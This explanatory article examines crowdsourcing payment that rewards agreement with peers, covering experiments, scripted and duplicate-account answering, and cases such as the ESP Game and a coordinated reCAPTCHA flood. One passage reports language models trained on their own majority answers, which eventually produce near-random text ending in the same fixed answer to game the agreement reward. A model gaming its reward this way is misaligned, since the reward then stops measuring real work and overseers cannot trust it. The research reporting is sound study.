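The rule with equal rewards for any match is almost exactly output agreement. Honesty was an equilibrium, unlike in the harmful-post example, because a player with gummy bears could expect an honest peer to have them too 66% of the time, and a player with M&M's could expect a match 59% of the time. About a third of the players started out honest, but by the end fewer than 4% of games were in the honest equilibrium. The payments didn't favour gummy bears, but they were slightly more common (55% of sweets), and players explained in the exit survey that they had deliberately settled on reporting the more common sweet. They earned $1.05 a round on average, more than honesty would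 have paid.

Coordination grew even faster when M&M's paid more. The share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% at the start to about 46% at the end. A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, whatever they had received, and another third switched to doing so during the game.

Gao and colleagues concluded that peer-based payment may do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically. Their experiment supports this for its own setting, which was close to ideal for coordination. Looking at a sweet takes no effort, so the payments could not improve anyone's work and could only give players a reason to misreport. The instructions made clear that any claim was acceptable, and the same people played together repeatedly. Players on flat pay also had no peers to watch, so some of their honesty may have come from playing alone rather than from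 how they were paid.

### Tasks on which agreement pay improved the answers

In *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?*, Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson (2016) got the opposite result with an ordinary reading task. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge three short texts for grammar, clarity and relevance to a love poem. Two were poem extracts with added spelling mistakes, and the third was a string of random words. Each question had three possible answers, scored from 0 to 2. The reference answers were the median judgements of five professors and tutors of English.

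One group of 50 workers received a flat $0.20. Another 50 received $0.20 plus a bonus of up to $0.10, which rose with the number of other workers who gave the same answers. The researchers averaged the workers' scores and measured the squared distance between that average and the experts' scores. With the bonus, this error fell from 0.290 to 0.270 on the first text, from 0.188 to 0.143 on the second and from 0.376 to 0.211 on the third.

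The 44% improvement on the third text is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Carvalho and colleagues report extremely small p-values, but they got them by drawing 100,000 random samples from the same 50 people in each group, and resampling cannot make up for having only 50 people. They also recruited the two groups for separate studies, and the second group could earn up to 50% more. Higher pay might have helped even if it had not been tied to agreement.

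Other experiments, however, also suggest that rewarding agreement with peers can improve accuracy. Carvalho and colleagues cite one by Huang and Fu in which workers told that their reward would depend on similarity to other workers' answers were more accurate than workers told that it would depend on matching known correct answers. Carvalho and colleagues also cite Shaw, Horton and Chen's *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011) as finding that payment based on similarity led to more accurate answers. One incentive in that experiment described the Bayesian truth serum, a more elaborate peer-based rule, so not all of its results concern plain output agreement. Gao and colleagues describe a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec in which psychologists offered that same rule admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did.

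### What could reconcile the experiments

Effort is probably part of the explanation. Judging a text takes attention, and a worker paid a flat $0.20 earns the same for skimming it. A bonus for agreement gives that worker a reason to read, provided the worker expects others to read too. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer-based payment may suit tasks on which answering honestly takes much more effort than answering strategically. That seems only partly right, because a bonus has more room to improve work that takes more effort, but the effort also makes giving the same answer every time more tempting to anyone who has thought of doing so.

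Workers also have to realise that a different answer might pay better. Carvalho and colleagues explain their result by "social projection", the tendency to assume that other people see things as you do. Someone who believes that their own answer is the most popular one expects to earn the most by giving it. In the harmful-post example, a worker who noticed harm and wrongly assumed that most others would notice it too would honestly answer "harmful".

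Feedback can correct such a mistake. The Halloween players saw what others had claimed and had 20 or more rounds to adjust, whereas the readers judged three texts once and did not communicate. Where M&M's paid more, few games began with everyone claiming M&M's, but nearly half ended that way. That payment rule would have looked much less harmful if the games had stopped after one round.

The questions differed too. Two children at the same house often receive different sweets, so even perfectly honest players would have matched only 63% of the time, whereas everyone who judged a text read the same words. The bonus helped most on the random words, which the experts gave the lowest possible score on all three criteria. Anyone who looked could see that the text made no sense and expect others to see it too. That makes the right answer close to common knowledge, a condition under which Waggoner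 and Chen's theorem supports paying for agreement.

None of these experiments varied effort, feedback and obviousness one at a time, so the relative importance of the three factors is uncertain. Regular platform work shares features with each experimental setting. The questions usually have content that workers can read, but workers answer thousands of them, and where pay depends on agreement, each approval or rejection gives them a hint about what others answered.

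### Language models trained to agree with themselves

Experiments with language models show what happens when something optimises for agreement much harder than people do. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each maths problem 32 times, took the most common answer as correct, and trained the model to make matching answers more likely. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on new problems as before training. On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which is the fixed-answer equilibrium. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, also measured gains from majority rewards, averaging 20.4 percentage points across 42 combinations of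 models and tests, but such gains depend on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that only models specialised in mathematics improved, and that a general model trained on science questions gained for a while and collapsed after 500 steps. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain why wrong majorities can do little damage at first: if the errors on different problems are unrelated, their effects on the model largely cancel out. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the direction of learning unchanged, whereas reversing the same share by a rule based on answer length changed it greatly. Even so, a model trained on true answers finished ahead, with 84.5% of its majority answers correct on a standard maths test, against 77.2% for the model trained on majority answers. The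 parallel with crowd workers is loose, because all of a model's answers come from the same system and every adjustment changes them together, as if one person ran all 32 accounts.

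## How identical automated answers become the majority

A crowd of workers can become as uniform as that language model if enough of its answers come from one script or chatbot. A script takes some effort to write, but each further answer takes almost none, one person can run it on many accounts, and all the copies give the same answer. McInnis and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk's terms prohibited workers from using automated tools or registering twice, while requesters were free to automate much of what they did. However, a rule that bases pay on agreement can reward this prohibited automation.

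### When automated answers match more often than honest ones

Suppose a requester asks yes-or-no questions, pays by output agreement, and picks each worker's peer at random. Honest workers are right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. A share *f* of all answers is automated, so the chance that a worker's peer is a script is also *f*.

Two honest workers match if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which gives 68%. Two copies of a script always match. If *c* is the chance that a script matches an honest worker, the match rates are:

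Honest worker: 0.68(1 − *f*) + *cf*

Script: *c*(1 − *f*) + *f*

If half the true answers are "yes" and the scripts always answer "yes", honest workers also say "yes" half the time, so *c* is 0.5. An honest worker then matches at a rate of 0.68 − 0.18*f* and a script at 0.5 + 0.5*f*. A lone script matches about 50% of the time, compared with 68% for an honest worker. But each additional script raises the match rate of the other scripts and lowers that of honest workers, and the two rates are equal at *f* = 0.18/0.68, or 26%. Above that share, a script earns more per answer than an honest worker.

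The threshold is still exactly 26% when three workers answer and those in the majority are paid. A worker in a panel of three loses the reward only if both of the others give the opposite answer. If each of the others says "yes" with probability *q*, answering "yes" instead of "no" raises the worker's chance of being paid by *q*² − (1 − *q*)². This simplifies to 2*q* − 1, which is also the advantage with a single peer.

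The threshold doesn't account for the honest worker's time. A lone script's match rate is 18 percentage points lower than the worker's, which loses it 1.8 cents on a ten-cent reward. If the worker values the effort of reading a question at more than that, the script comes out ahead. The same difference in effort makes scripts hard to discourage. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis describes an experiment that punished bad answers with delays and pages that failed to load, which soon made careless people give up but didn't stop bots.

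Scripts do even better when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the true answers are "yes", honest workers who are right 80% of the time say "yes" 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A script that always says "yes" matches an honest worker 74% of the time, while honest workers match one another only 68% of the time, so the script earns more however many other scripts there are.

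This script is also right more often than the honest workers, 90% of the time against 80%, so testing it on questions with known answers wouldn't expose it if those answers came in the same proportions. Ipeirotis gives a similar example in which workers rate websites and 85% of the sites suit a general audience. Someone who gives every site that rating is wrong 15% of the time, while a good worker is wrong 20% of the time. The chief executive of AdSafe, the company that wanted the ratings, is wrong 73% of the time, mostly from rating sites one step too strictly. A requester could correct for that strictness and recover nearly all the right ratings, but the fixed answer contains no information about any particular site.

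Suppose instead that some workers copy their answers from one language model, which is also right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to people's. A copier then matches an honest worker 68% of the time, just as another honest worker would. Copiers always match one another, so their overall rate is 0.68 + 0.32*f*, where *f* is the share of other workers who copy, while the honest rate stays at 68%. A lone copier earns as much as an honest worker for less effort, and copiers earn more once there are two of them. If the model were right 95% of the time, even a lone copier would match honest workers 77% of the time and earn more than they do.

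| Automated answers | Honest worker's match rate | Automated match rate | Automation earns more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", half the true answers are "yes" | 0.68 − 0.18*f* | 0.5 + 0.5*f* | above *f* = 26% |
| Always "yes", 90% of the true answers are "yes" | 0.68 + 0.06*f* | 0.74 + 0.26*f* | at any *f* |
| Copied from one model that is 80% accurate | 0.68 | 0.68 + 0.32*f* | from the second copier |

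All of these rates assume that questions are assigned to workers at random. If one person has two accounts on the same panel of three and submits the same answer from both, those accounts form a majority and always earn the reward. The third worker earns it only if their answer happens to match. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) calls the use of many such accounts a Sybil attack, and warns that careful, independent workers on the same task may be rejected even if the shared answers are random.

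### What automation does to the vote

The damage to the result falls on questions that the automated answer gets wrong. On those questions, a vote is correct only if it comes from an honest worker who is right, which happens with probability 0.8(1 − *f*). Putting this figure into the majority formula gives:

| Share of answers automated | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
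| 0% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 20% | 70.5% | 74.9% | 78.3% |
| 30% | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.9% |
| 40% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Additional votes stop helping when 0.8(1 − *f*) falls to one half, at *f* = 37.5%. Above that value, buying more votes makes the majority answer less likely to be correct.

*Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) also analyses the rule of collecting votes until one answer has a set lead. This rule runs into the same limit. When 40% of answers are automated, requiring a lead of two gives the right result 46% of the time on these questions. Requiring a lead of four lowers this to 42% and takes about 16 votes on average.

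A requester who looks only at average accuracy may not notice the automated answers. When the automated answer is right, the scripts add correct votes, and with 40% of answers automated, the majority of three votes is then right 96% of the time. Average accuracy still drops from 89.6% to 71.5% if the scripts always answer "yes" and half the true answers are "yes", but only to 86.2% if they copy answers from the 80% accurate model. If 90% of the true answers are "yes", the always-"yes" scripts raise average accuracy to 91.1%, but more than half of the questions whose true answer is "no" get the wrong majority answer. Those errors outweigh the gain in average accuracy when the requester is looking for the rare answer, such as a harmful post.

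In *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff asked 33 Mechanical Turk workers to judge how relevant 100 documents were to search queries, on a five-point scale. Three of the workers (9%) mostly repeated two of the five labels. Their answers matched the consensus 35% of the time, compared with 20% for workers who appeared to answer at random and 75% for careful workers. Such low agreement is to be expected when so few workers repeat labels and the labels they repeat differ.

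In their simulations, a check that removed workers whose answers were far from the consensus worked well while fewer than 15% of workers repeated fixed answers. As that share rose further, the check increasingly failed because these workers' answers matched often enough to shift the consensus. The 15% figure depends on their five-point scale and on a simulated crowd that also contained random guessers, so it is not directly comparable with the 37.5% above.

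### How honest workers get rejected and leave

When the requester pays only workers who vote with the majority, automated votes also increase the number of honest workers who go unpaid. For example, consider panels of three where scripts always answer "yes" and the correct answers are evenly split between "yes" and "no". If a worker correctly answers "no", the chance that the other two outvote them is 4% in an honest crowd, 19% if 30% of answers are automated, and 27% if 40% are.

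Requesters can then no longer use approval rates to identify good workers. A single script in an otherwise honest crowd would have an approval rate of 66%, against 84% for honest workers, so a requester who required 80% would keep the script out. When scripts supply 40% of the answers, their rate rises to 88% and that of honest workers falls to 79%, so the same requirement admits the scripts and excludes the honest workers.

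If the excluded workers leave, *f* rises, and those who remain are rejected more often. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes study this kind of shift in workers' behaviour in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*. They use replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less.

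Suppose that after each round of work, the numbers of scripts and honest workers change in proportion to their match rates, while newcomers or departures keep the crowd the same size. Under output agreement, the model then predicts that the share of answers from always-"yes" scripts will grow if it starts above 26% and shrink if it starts below. A starting share of 30% reaches 39% after six rounds, which is past the point where extra votes do harm, and 93% after fifteen. A starting share of 20% falls to about 2% in fifteen rounds. With one common answer or one shared model, no starting share is safe.

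Shnayder and colleagues also found, in simulated examples, that under output agreement a crowd could end with everyone giving one fixed answer even when at least half the workers began by answering honestly. They say the results need testing with real people.

Real people have taken some of these steps. In the Halloween experiment by Gao and colleagues, many players switched from answering honestly to giving the same answer every time, though they did so by hand and nobody lost access to the game for disagreeing.

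Workers also avoid requesters who treat them badly, though the evidence concerns rejection and low pay in general. Silberman and Irani cite an experiment in which requesters with good reputations among workers attracted them at nearly twice the rate of requesters with bad ones. They also quote Ipeirotis, who in 2010 called Mechanical Turk "a market for lemons". He argued that requesters could not tell good workers from bad, so they offered everyone a price suited to the average. Good workers then left, and the price fell further. He later thought that changes to the platform had improved matters.

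Turkopticon reports that some rejected workers stay on the platform and take the worst-paid tasks until their approval rates recover. The requesters who post those tasks may therefore gain workers whom other requesters lose.

Nobody appears to have followed a single crowd from the point where automated answers start winning votes to the point where honest workers leave because of it. The match rates and the failure of the majority vote follow from the assumptions, but it is not known how fast honest workers would leave or whether a requester would notice the problem first. Thousands of identical "yes" answers are easy to spot, but answers copied from a decent model are harder because they vary from question to question and are mostly right.

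### What would break the loop

Shuffling the answer options removes the advantage of a script that always ticks the first box. On a two-option question, the script then matches another copy of itself, or an honest worker, only half the time. This rate stays at 50% however many copies there are, and honest workers earn more as long as any are left. Asking about equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases also helps, because a fixed answer then matches honest workers less often.

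When a question has many possible answers, workers may find it harder to settle on the same one. Shnayder and colleagues suggest this may be why workers in an experiment by Faltings, Pu and Tran, unlike the Halloween players, did not seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. None of these changes affects people who copy from a chatbot, because the chatbot can read the options in any order.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that two accounts under one person's control will answer the same question. If someone has 10 of the 1,000 available accounts and the platform draws panels of three at random, two or more of the 10 appear together on about one panel in 3,700. On Mechanical Turk, workers chose their own tasks, so assignment was not random. Random assignment offers much less protection against many separate people who use the same chatbot, because any two of them will agree.

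A requester could also keep the majority answer but pay for all good-faith work. Honest workers would then no longer lose money or approval for disagreeing with the majority, which is what pushes them out. Gao and colleagues suspect that the Halloween players on flat pay mostly stayed honest because they saw no point in looking for another strategy, whereas peer-based pay may have prompted players to look for one. But when a task requires reading, as theirs did not, running a script takes less effort than answering honestly even under flat pay, so the requester needs some other way to recognise good faith.

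Ipeirotis also objects to paying everyone above a quality threshold and nobody below it, because good workers then have no reason to exceed the threshold and decent, useful workers below it lose their jobs. The alternative in the slides is to scale pay to how much information a worker's answers provide, so someone who always chooses the same label would earn nothing.

Another option is to pay workers for matching on the same question more often than they match across different questions. In the two-answer examples that Shnayder and colleagues tested, this rule brought the crowd back to honest answers from any starting mix of strategies. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves a similar result for workers who adjust their answers based on past rewards. In Shnayder and colleagues' examples, however, dishonest workers gave the same answer to every question, whereas a chatbot's answers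 change with the question.

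## Recorded cases of coordinated, scripted and duplicate answering

Each recorded case shows only part of this process. In games that awarded points for matching, people coordinated on meaningless answers. On paid platforms, researchers found workers who repeated one answer and people who ran dozens of accounts, but their pay did not depend on agreeing with anyone.

| Case | Reward for matching | Automation |
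|---|---|---|
| ESP Game, from 2003 | Points | No attack reported |
| Google Image Labeler, 2006–07 | Points | Suspected, never shown |
| Label-guessing program, 2009 | Points | Shown, by the researchers who built it |
| reCAPTCHA flood, 2009 | None | None in the flood, which people typed by hand |
| Relevance judgements, 2011 | None, flat pay | Not shown |
| Survey "bots", 2018 | None, flat pay or a bonus for care | Suspected, alongside clear signs of people |
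| One survey run four times, 2013–22 | None, flat pay | Suspected, but the answers point to people |
| Duplicate accounts, 2022 | None, flat pay | Suspected, but behaviour points to people |

### Games that awarded points for matching

The ESP Game, which awarded points when two players typed the same word for an image, went online in August 2003. Von Ahn and Dabbish report in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* that the players were strangers and could not see each other's guesses. They had two and a half minutes to label 15 images and earned a large bonus for agreeing on all of them. Players were told to "think like each other" and were never asked to describe the image. In four months, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels.

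Von Ahn and Dabbish foresaw that a large group might agree, perhaps through a popular website, to type "a" for every image. Their main defence was random pairing. The server started games only every 30 seconds, so friends could not pair up by logging in together, and it never paired two players with the same internet address. If players suddenly began agreeing much faster than usual, the operators could pair them with recordings of earlier games, which would not contain the agreed word.

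The game also banned later pairs from using a word that an earlier pair had agreed on for the same image, which pushed them towards more specific labels. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggested also banning the word for the rest of the pair's session, and accepting a label only after several pairs had chosen it. The game then required only one. If 10% of players follow the same plan, random pairing puts two of them together 1% of the time. If a label needs two pairs, the chance that the first two pairs to see an image are both following the plan is one in 10,000. In a 2006 talk, von Ahn said the system also gave players test images with known labels, and kept a player's guesses only if the player labelled those images properly.

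Von Ahn and Dabbish did not report an attack. Problems arose after Google licensed the game and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, on 31 August 2006. Under the early rules, described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Image Labeler Addictive* (2006), players had 90 seconds with a random partner and earned points whenever their labels matched. Shostack + Friends Blog (2006) praised the design, reasoning that anonymous partners could not collude in advance and had too little time to work out a signal.

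Within a month, players were seeing signs of collusion, which many described in comments on *Google Image Labeler Game*, a blog post by Google engineer Matt Cutts. Partners were typing "abrasives", "accretion", "bequeathing", "carcinoma", "congenita" and "googley" for images that had nothing to do with those words. One player ran out of sensible guesses, pasted in several of the words and scored a match on "bequeathing". The partner's other guesses were "yellow" and "stamp". Another player saw "diphosphonate" among the banned words for an unrelated image. Banned words came from earlier matches, so at least one pair had probably already agreed on the word and added it to Google's data.

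Players could learn the list without talking to each other because the game showed them their partner's guesses. Some then adopted the words for fun or for points. Players also noticed that the same word would not work on two images in a row, which may be why there was a list instead of a single code word.

It is unknown whether software typed any of these words. One commenter pointed out that the odd words were often there as soon as the image appeared, faster than a person could type them. Others blamed advertisers, a rival company, or an experiment by Google itself. A simpler possibility is that a person typed "carcinoma" once and the game replayed it many times, since Google paired the spare player with a recording when an odd number of people were playing.

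By 7 February 2007, Google had filtered out the listed words. Some images had become cues for those words. When these images appeared, players immediately saw a message that their partner wanted to pass, and in March Google temporarily removed the images. The filter stopped that list, but players could still earn points by agreeing on another. By May, Google had also replaced the flat 100 points per match with 50 to 150 points, depending on how specific the label was.

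Players could also earn points without a code word or any knowledge of the image. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, built a program that played Google Image Labeler using only the list of banned words. If the list contained "car" and "suv", the program tried "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck". It ranked each possible label *t* by a standard formula:

score(*t*) = P(*t*) × the product, over all banned words *s*, of P(*s* already present | *t* comes next)

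A word ranked high if it was common overall and usually came after the words already on the list. The researchers slowed the program to one guess every 4.4 seconds, close to the human rate of one every 5.1 seconds. In 205 test games with human partners, it found a match on 69% of 1,335 images, including 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one banned word. These figures imply a match rate of about one in ten on the other 230 images, so the program depended almost entirely on what earlier players had agreed on.

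The matches were mostly plausible labels, unlike "carcinoma", but they added little information. For example, 81% of the images labelled "guy" already had the label "man". Google's new scoring hardly discouraged such guesses. When the researchers had the program aim for points instead of matches, its first guess stayed the same 95% of the time.

Robertson and colleagues proposed scoring labels by how surprising they were, using −log₂ of a label's predicted probability. A label with a predicted chance of one in four would earn 2 points, and one with a chance of one in 1,024 would earn 10. Their own program's guesses would earn fewer points under this system, but code words could earn more, because a word like "carcinoma" is a very unlikely label for a flower. They also suggested hiding the banned words and giving no points for matching on one, which would have removed the program's only source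 of information. They left testing these ideas with players to future work.

### The attempt to flood reCAPTCHA

reCAPTCHA, which von Ahn also helped to create, collected agreement from people who were trying to do something else. Websites used it to keep out automated programs by asking visitors to type two distorted words from scanned books and newspapers. The system knew one of them, the control word, and let the visitor through if they typed it correctly. The visitor's answer for the other word counted as a vote on what it said.

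In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues counted each person's answer as one vote and the guesses of two text-recognition programs as half a vote each. An answer needed at least 2.5 votes to be accepted. On a sample of 24,080 words, this method transcribed 99.1% correctly, compared with 83.5% for ordinary text-recognition software.

They had considered whether someone could submit false answers in bulk, and judged it infeasible. To turn a false answer into a new control word, an attacker would have to get three different control words right, and the chance of guessing all three was one in 10¹⁵. That calculation applies only to a program guessing at random, because a person can read the control words.

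In April 2009, a group that called itself Anonymous coordinated its answers to reCAPTCHA in an attempt to corrupt it. The group had been using scripts to manipulate *Time* magazine's online poll of the world's most influential people, and the scripts stopped working when *Time* added reCAPTCHA. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), the group first tried and failed to read the words automatically. Members then typed the control word correctly and entered the same obscene word for the other one, hoping that it would become the accepted answer often enough for their scripts to work again.

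Von Ahn told Music Machinery that the attempt was far from succeeding. The group had submitted about 200,000 entries, while reCAPTCHA handled over 400 million a week and showed each word to several random users. He estimated that the group would have needed at least 100 times as many entries, and said other safeguards would have stopped it even then.

The arithmetic supports him. Even if all 200,000 entries had contained the false word and arrived in one week, they would have made up only 0.05% of the total. The chance that the first three people shown a given word were all taking part would have been about one in eight billion. With 100 times as many false entries, it would have been one in 8,000. Random assignment worked here because the crowd was so large. If the site had collected only a million entries, the same 200,000 would have been a fifth of the total, and the chance would have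 been one in 125.

The group went back to voting by hand. The reCAPTCHA support team, replying to Scott C (2009) in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, called this a manual attack that had taken hundreds of hours. The control word alone decided who got through, so visitors were neither rewarded for agreeing on the unknown word nor penalized for answering it falsely. The transcription therefore depended on most visitors being honest.

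### Repeated answers on paid tasks

The Mechanical Turk workers studied by Vuurens and colleagues had no reason to match one another either, since every task paid five cents. The researchers compared the 33 workers' 850 answers with the majority, then sorted the workers into types by hand. They classed 55% as careful and 6% as apparently trying but imprecise. Of the rest, three workers mostly repeated two labels, 21% of the 33 seemed to answer at random, and 9% apparently mixed random answers with real ones.

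These types are informed guesses about motive, because the researchers had no direct evidence of what the workers were thinking or whether any of them used a script. They also measured accuracy against the majority answer, to which all 33 workers had contributed, so a worker who was right when most were wrong would have seemed less accurate than they were.

Vuurens and colleagues argue that workers who repeat a label are more likely than random guessers to agree with one another over long stretches of questions. In their simulation, each repeater mostly gave one label, switched to a second label 10% of the time, and entered a random label another 10% of the time. Two repeaters match about 85% of the time while they are on the same label and about 4% of the time while they are on different labels, compared with 20% for two random guessers.

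If repeaters choose their labels evenly from the five available, these rates average the same 20%. Repeating an answer therefore raises average agreement only if workers tend to favour the same label, such as the middle or most common one. Even without a shared favourite, the matches come in long runs, so some repeaters will look reliable over a whole batch of questions and may pass a check based on agreement.

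The researchers therefore combined two checks, one for workers whose answers were far from the consensus and one for repeated patterns that contained many errors. Together they flagged 13 of the 33 real workers. The flagged workers had matched the majority on 31% of their answers and the others on 72%. This difference is encouraging, but it arises partly because the checks used the consensus to decide whom to flag. In simulations where half the workers were spammers, the full set of methods gave results 9% more accurate than gold questions and a majority vote.

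### The bot alarm of 2018

In the summer of 2018, researchers running surveys on Mechanical Turk noticed many poor answers coming from the same few locations, and some suspected bots. *Data contamination on MTurk* (2018), by the political scientist Tim Ryan, describes one affected survey in detail. Ryan and Yanna Krupnikov had collected 1,097 responses about a fictional politician called Mike Harper. Of these, 68 came from a single location in Buffalo, New York. In 47 of the 68, the respondent claimed to be 30 years old, and in 46 of those 47 the respondent also claimed to be male.

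The survey included a timed sorting test, which people often fail because they press keys without reading. The failure rate was 96% for the Buffalo responses and 10% for responses from locations that appeared only once. Ryan concluded that at least 9.4% of all responses were fraudulent.

Ryan found signs of both people and software. Some answers mentioned details from a four-minute video that participants had watched, such as Harper's job as a history teacher, so somebody had paid attention to it. One answer mentioned a fact that appeared only in a version of the study not assigned to that account, so the same person or program must have been behind more than one account. But accounts taking the survey at the same time gave identical answers about breakfast. He took this as conclusive evidence that a computer was helping, although a person copying text between several open windows could produce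 the same pattern.

TurkPrime, a company that provided research tools for Mechanical Turk, investigated that summer. Its findings appear in *These Aren't the Bots You're Looking For*, by the Association for Psychological Science (APS). TurkPrime traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms, buildings full of computers that people can use remotely. Someone abroad can connect through an American server farm and appear to be in the United States.

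TurkPrime then gave a new survey to 140 respondents from those locations and 100 from elsewhere. Both groups passed tests designed to catch bots. The server-farm group did worse on tests of American culture and English, and almost all of its written answers were ungrammatical. TurkPrime concluded that the poor data came from people with limited English. The bot tests show that people were present, but do not rule out software that filled in part of the survey for them.

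None of these workers earned more by agreeing. Ryan and Krupnikov paid one group $1.75 each and another group $0.10 each plus a $1.50 bonus for not rushing the sorting test. About 30% of each group failed the test.

TurkPrime responded with tools that let researchers block suspicious or repeated locations. The tools could not catch every fraudulent response. Of 64 responses in Ryan's data that ended with just "good" or "nice", 20 came from outside Buffalo, and many of those looked equally fraudulent. Blocking every repeated location would also have removed genuine respondents who lived near one another.

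### One survey, run four times

*Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues, 2023) measured declining quality by running nearly the same survey, about who owns and controls material on social media, four times over nine years. Each survey required workers to be based in the United States and to have an approval rate of 95%.

| Date | Unusable responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
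| October 2013 | 6 of 250 | 2.4% |
| April 2018 | 26 of 500 | 5.2% |
| February 2019 | 62 of 500 | 12.4% |
| June 2022 | 222 of 250 | 88.8% |

The researchers gave each response penalty points for failed reading checks, missing or nonsensical answers, and finishing in under six and a half minutes. Two judges assessed the 2022 responses separately and agreed on 241 of the 250. The 2022 figure is only a snapshot, since all 250 responses arrived within about two hours on one Monday afternoon.

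Marshall and colleagues attribute the bad answers more to poor English than to bots or bad faith. Asked to describe "the last time" they had removed something from a social network, almost 10% of the 2022 respondents gave a literal time, such as "11:00 PM". Others seemed to have typed the question into a search engine and copied the result. When the survey asked where two characters called Greg and Homer worked, at least 17 people gave answers related to *The Simpsons*, although the correct answer was in the text. The wrong answers varied so much that the researchers doubted a single tool or bot had produced them. ChatGPT cannot have been the cause, because OpenAI released it only that November.

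The reading checks no longer reliably separated usable responses from unusable ones. In 2022, 26 of the 28 usable responses passed both checks, but so did 69 of the 222 unusable ones. A requester who kept every response that passed would have had 95 responses, 73% of them unusable.

The average ratings had also become nearly uniform. The survey asked people to rate their agreement with 25 statements from 1 to 7. In 2013, the average ratings of the most and least popular statements were 4.23 points apart. In the uncleaned 2022 data, all 25 averages fell between 4.54 and 5.18. A requester who looked only at these averages would have concluded that workers mildly agreed with every statement, including those that earlier workers had rejected.

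Small groups of accounts gave the same unusual wrong answers. Five completed the sentence "Susie is looking for a job as a" with "women", when the correct answer was "journalist". Six others named the characters' employer as "health care", in various spellings, and most of them had pasted in different parts of Facebook's help pages. Five of those six had the survey open at overlapping times. Marshall and colleagues could not tell whether one person was using several accounts or several people were working together.

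According to Marshall and colleagues, Amazon acknowledged identity fraud on the platform in 2019 and had acted against it by 2020, but workers or middlemen had evidently found ways around its measures.

### One person behind many accounts

Two other studies from 2022 give much stronger evidence of duplicate accounts, because their designs happened to leave traces of them. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (Wang, Jui and Thorpe, 2025) describes tests of ways to help people create passwords and remember PINs. Workers needed a 95% approval rate and at least 500 completed tasks, and received fixed payments of up to $1.20. Wang, Jui and Thorpe call the duplicate accounts "puppets" and the people who run them "puppeteers".

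In the first study, 558 accounts each created a password. Many chose the same unusual passwords, so the researchers estimated how common each was by checking a collection of 5.6 billion leaked passwords. They attributed 193 accounts (35%) to 31 people, who each had between two and 57 accounts. The password shared by 57 accounts appears only about 22 times in the collection, so coincidence is not a realistic explanation.

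The evidence for the smaller groups is less certain. Wang and colleagues calculated the chance that a particular password would repeat, which is much lower than the chance that at least one password would. The five pairs of accounts with the most common passwords could include a coincidence, but removing all five would lower the total by only ten accounts. A group of 19 accounts is more doubtful because their shared password makes up one in 800 of those leaked, and people inventing a throwaway password for a survey may choose an obvious one more often than they would for a real account.

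The second study gave each participant a random four-digit PIN and stored it in the browser. Anyone who returned with another account and was placed in the same experimental group got the same PIN. By this measure, about 55% of nearly 700 accounts shared a browser with at least one other. The method would miss duplicates in different groups and could count different people who shared a computer as duplicates.

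Wang and colleagues put the chance of an accidental match in the largest group at 0.00016, but that is the chance for one particular PIN. With 181 people and 10,000 possible PINs, the chance that at least two people share a PIN is about 80%. Across all four groups, about six pairs, or 12 accounts, would match by accident. The researchers flagged at least 384 accounts, so this correction hardly changes the result.

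The behaviour recorded in the password study looked human. Accounts that appeared to belong to the same person scrolled and searched differently, and the few that returned for a second session often got their password wrong. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of bots, though they allow that some people may have automated parts of the work. They also found established accounts advertised for sale or rent on Facebook, so a good approval rate did not guarantee that the person answering had earned it.

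The duplicates changed the results of the password study. After removing the suspect accounts, the researchers found that the group shown a new design had chosen significantly stronger passwords (p = 0.002). The difference was not significant when those accounts were included (p = 0.466).

Only one of the 31 people with multiple accounts in the password study gave the same multiple-choice answers from every account. They received flat pay, so they had no reason to make their answers match, as they would have if they had been paid for agreement. If a requester had drawn panels of three at random from the 558 accounts, the person with 57 of them would have controlled the majority on about one panel in 35.

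## Workers who take their answers from language models

In most of these cases, people needed a shared word list, an agreed plan or control of several accounts to give matching answers. Workers who ask the same chatbot the same question need none of these. Their answers can match far more often than independent answers would, even if they live in different countries, hold one account each and mean no harm.

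### How strangers end up with the same answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and builds its answer from likely ones, usually with some randomness. When one of a question's few fixed options gets most of the probability, nearly everyone who asks will receive that option. Randomness matters more on open questions, where many answers are about equally likely, so the paragraphs workers copy from a model are similar but not identical.

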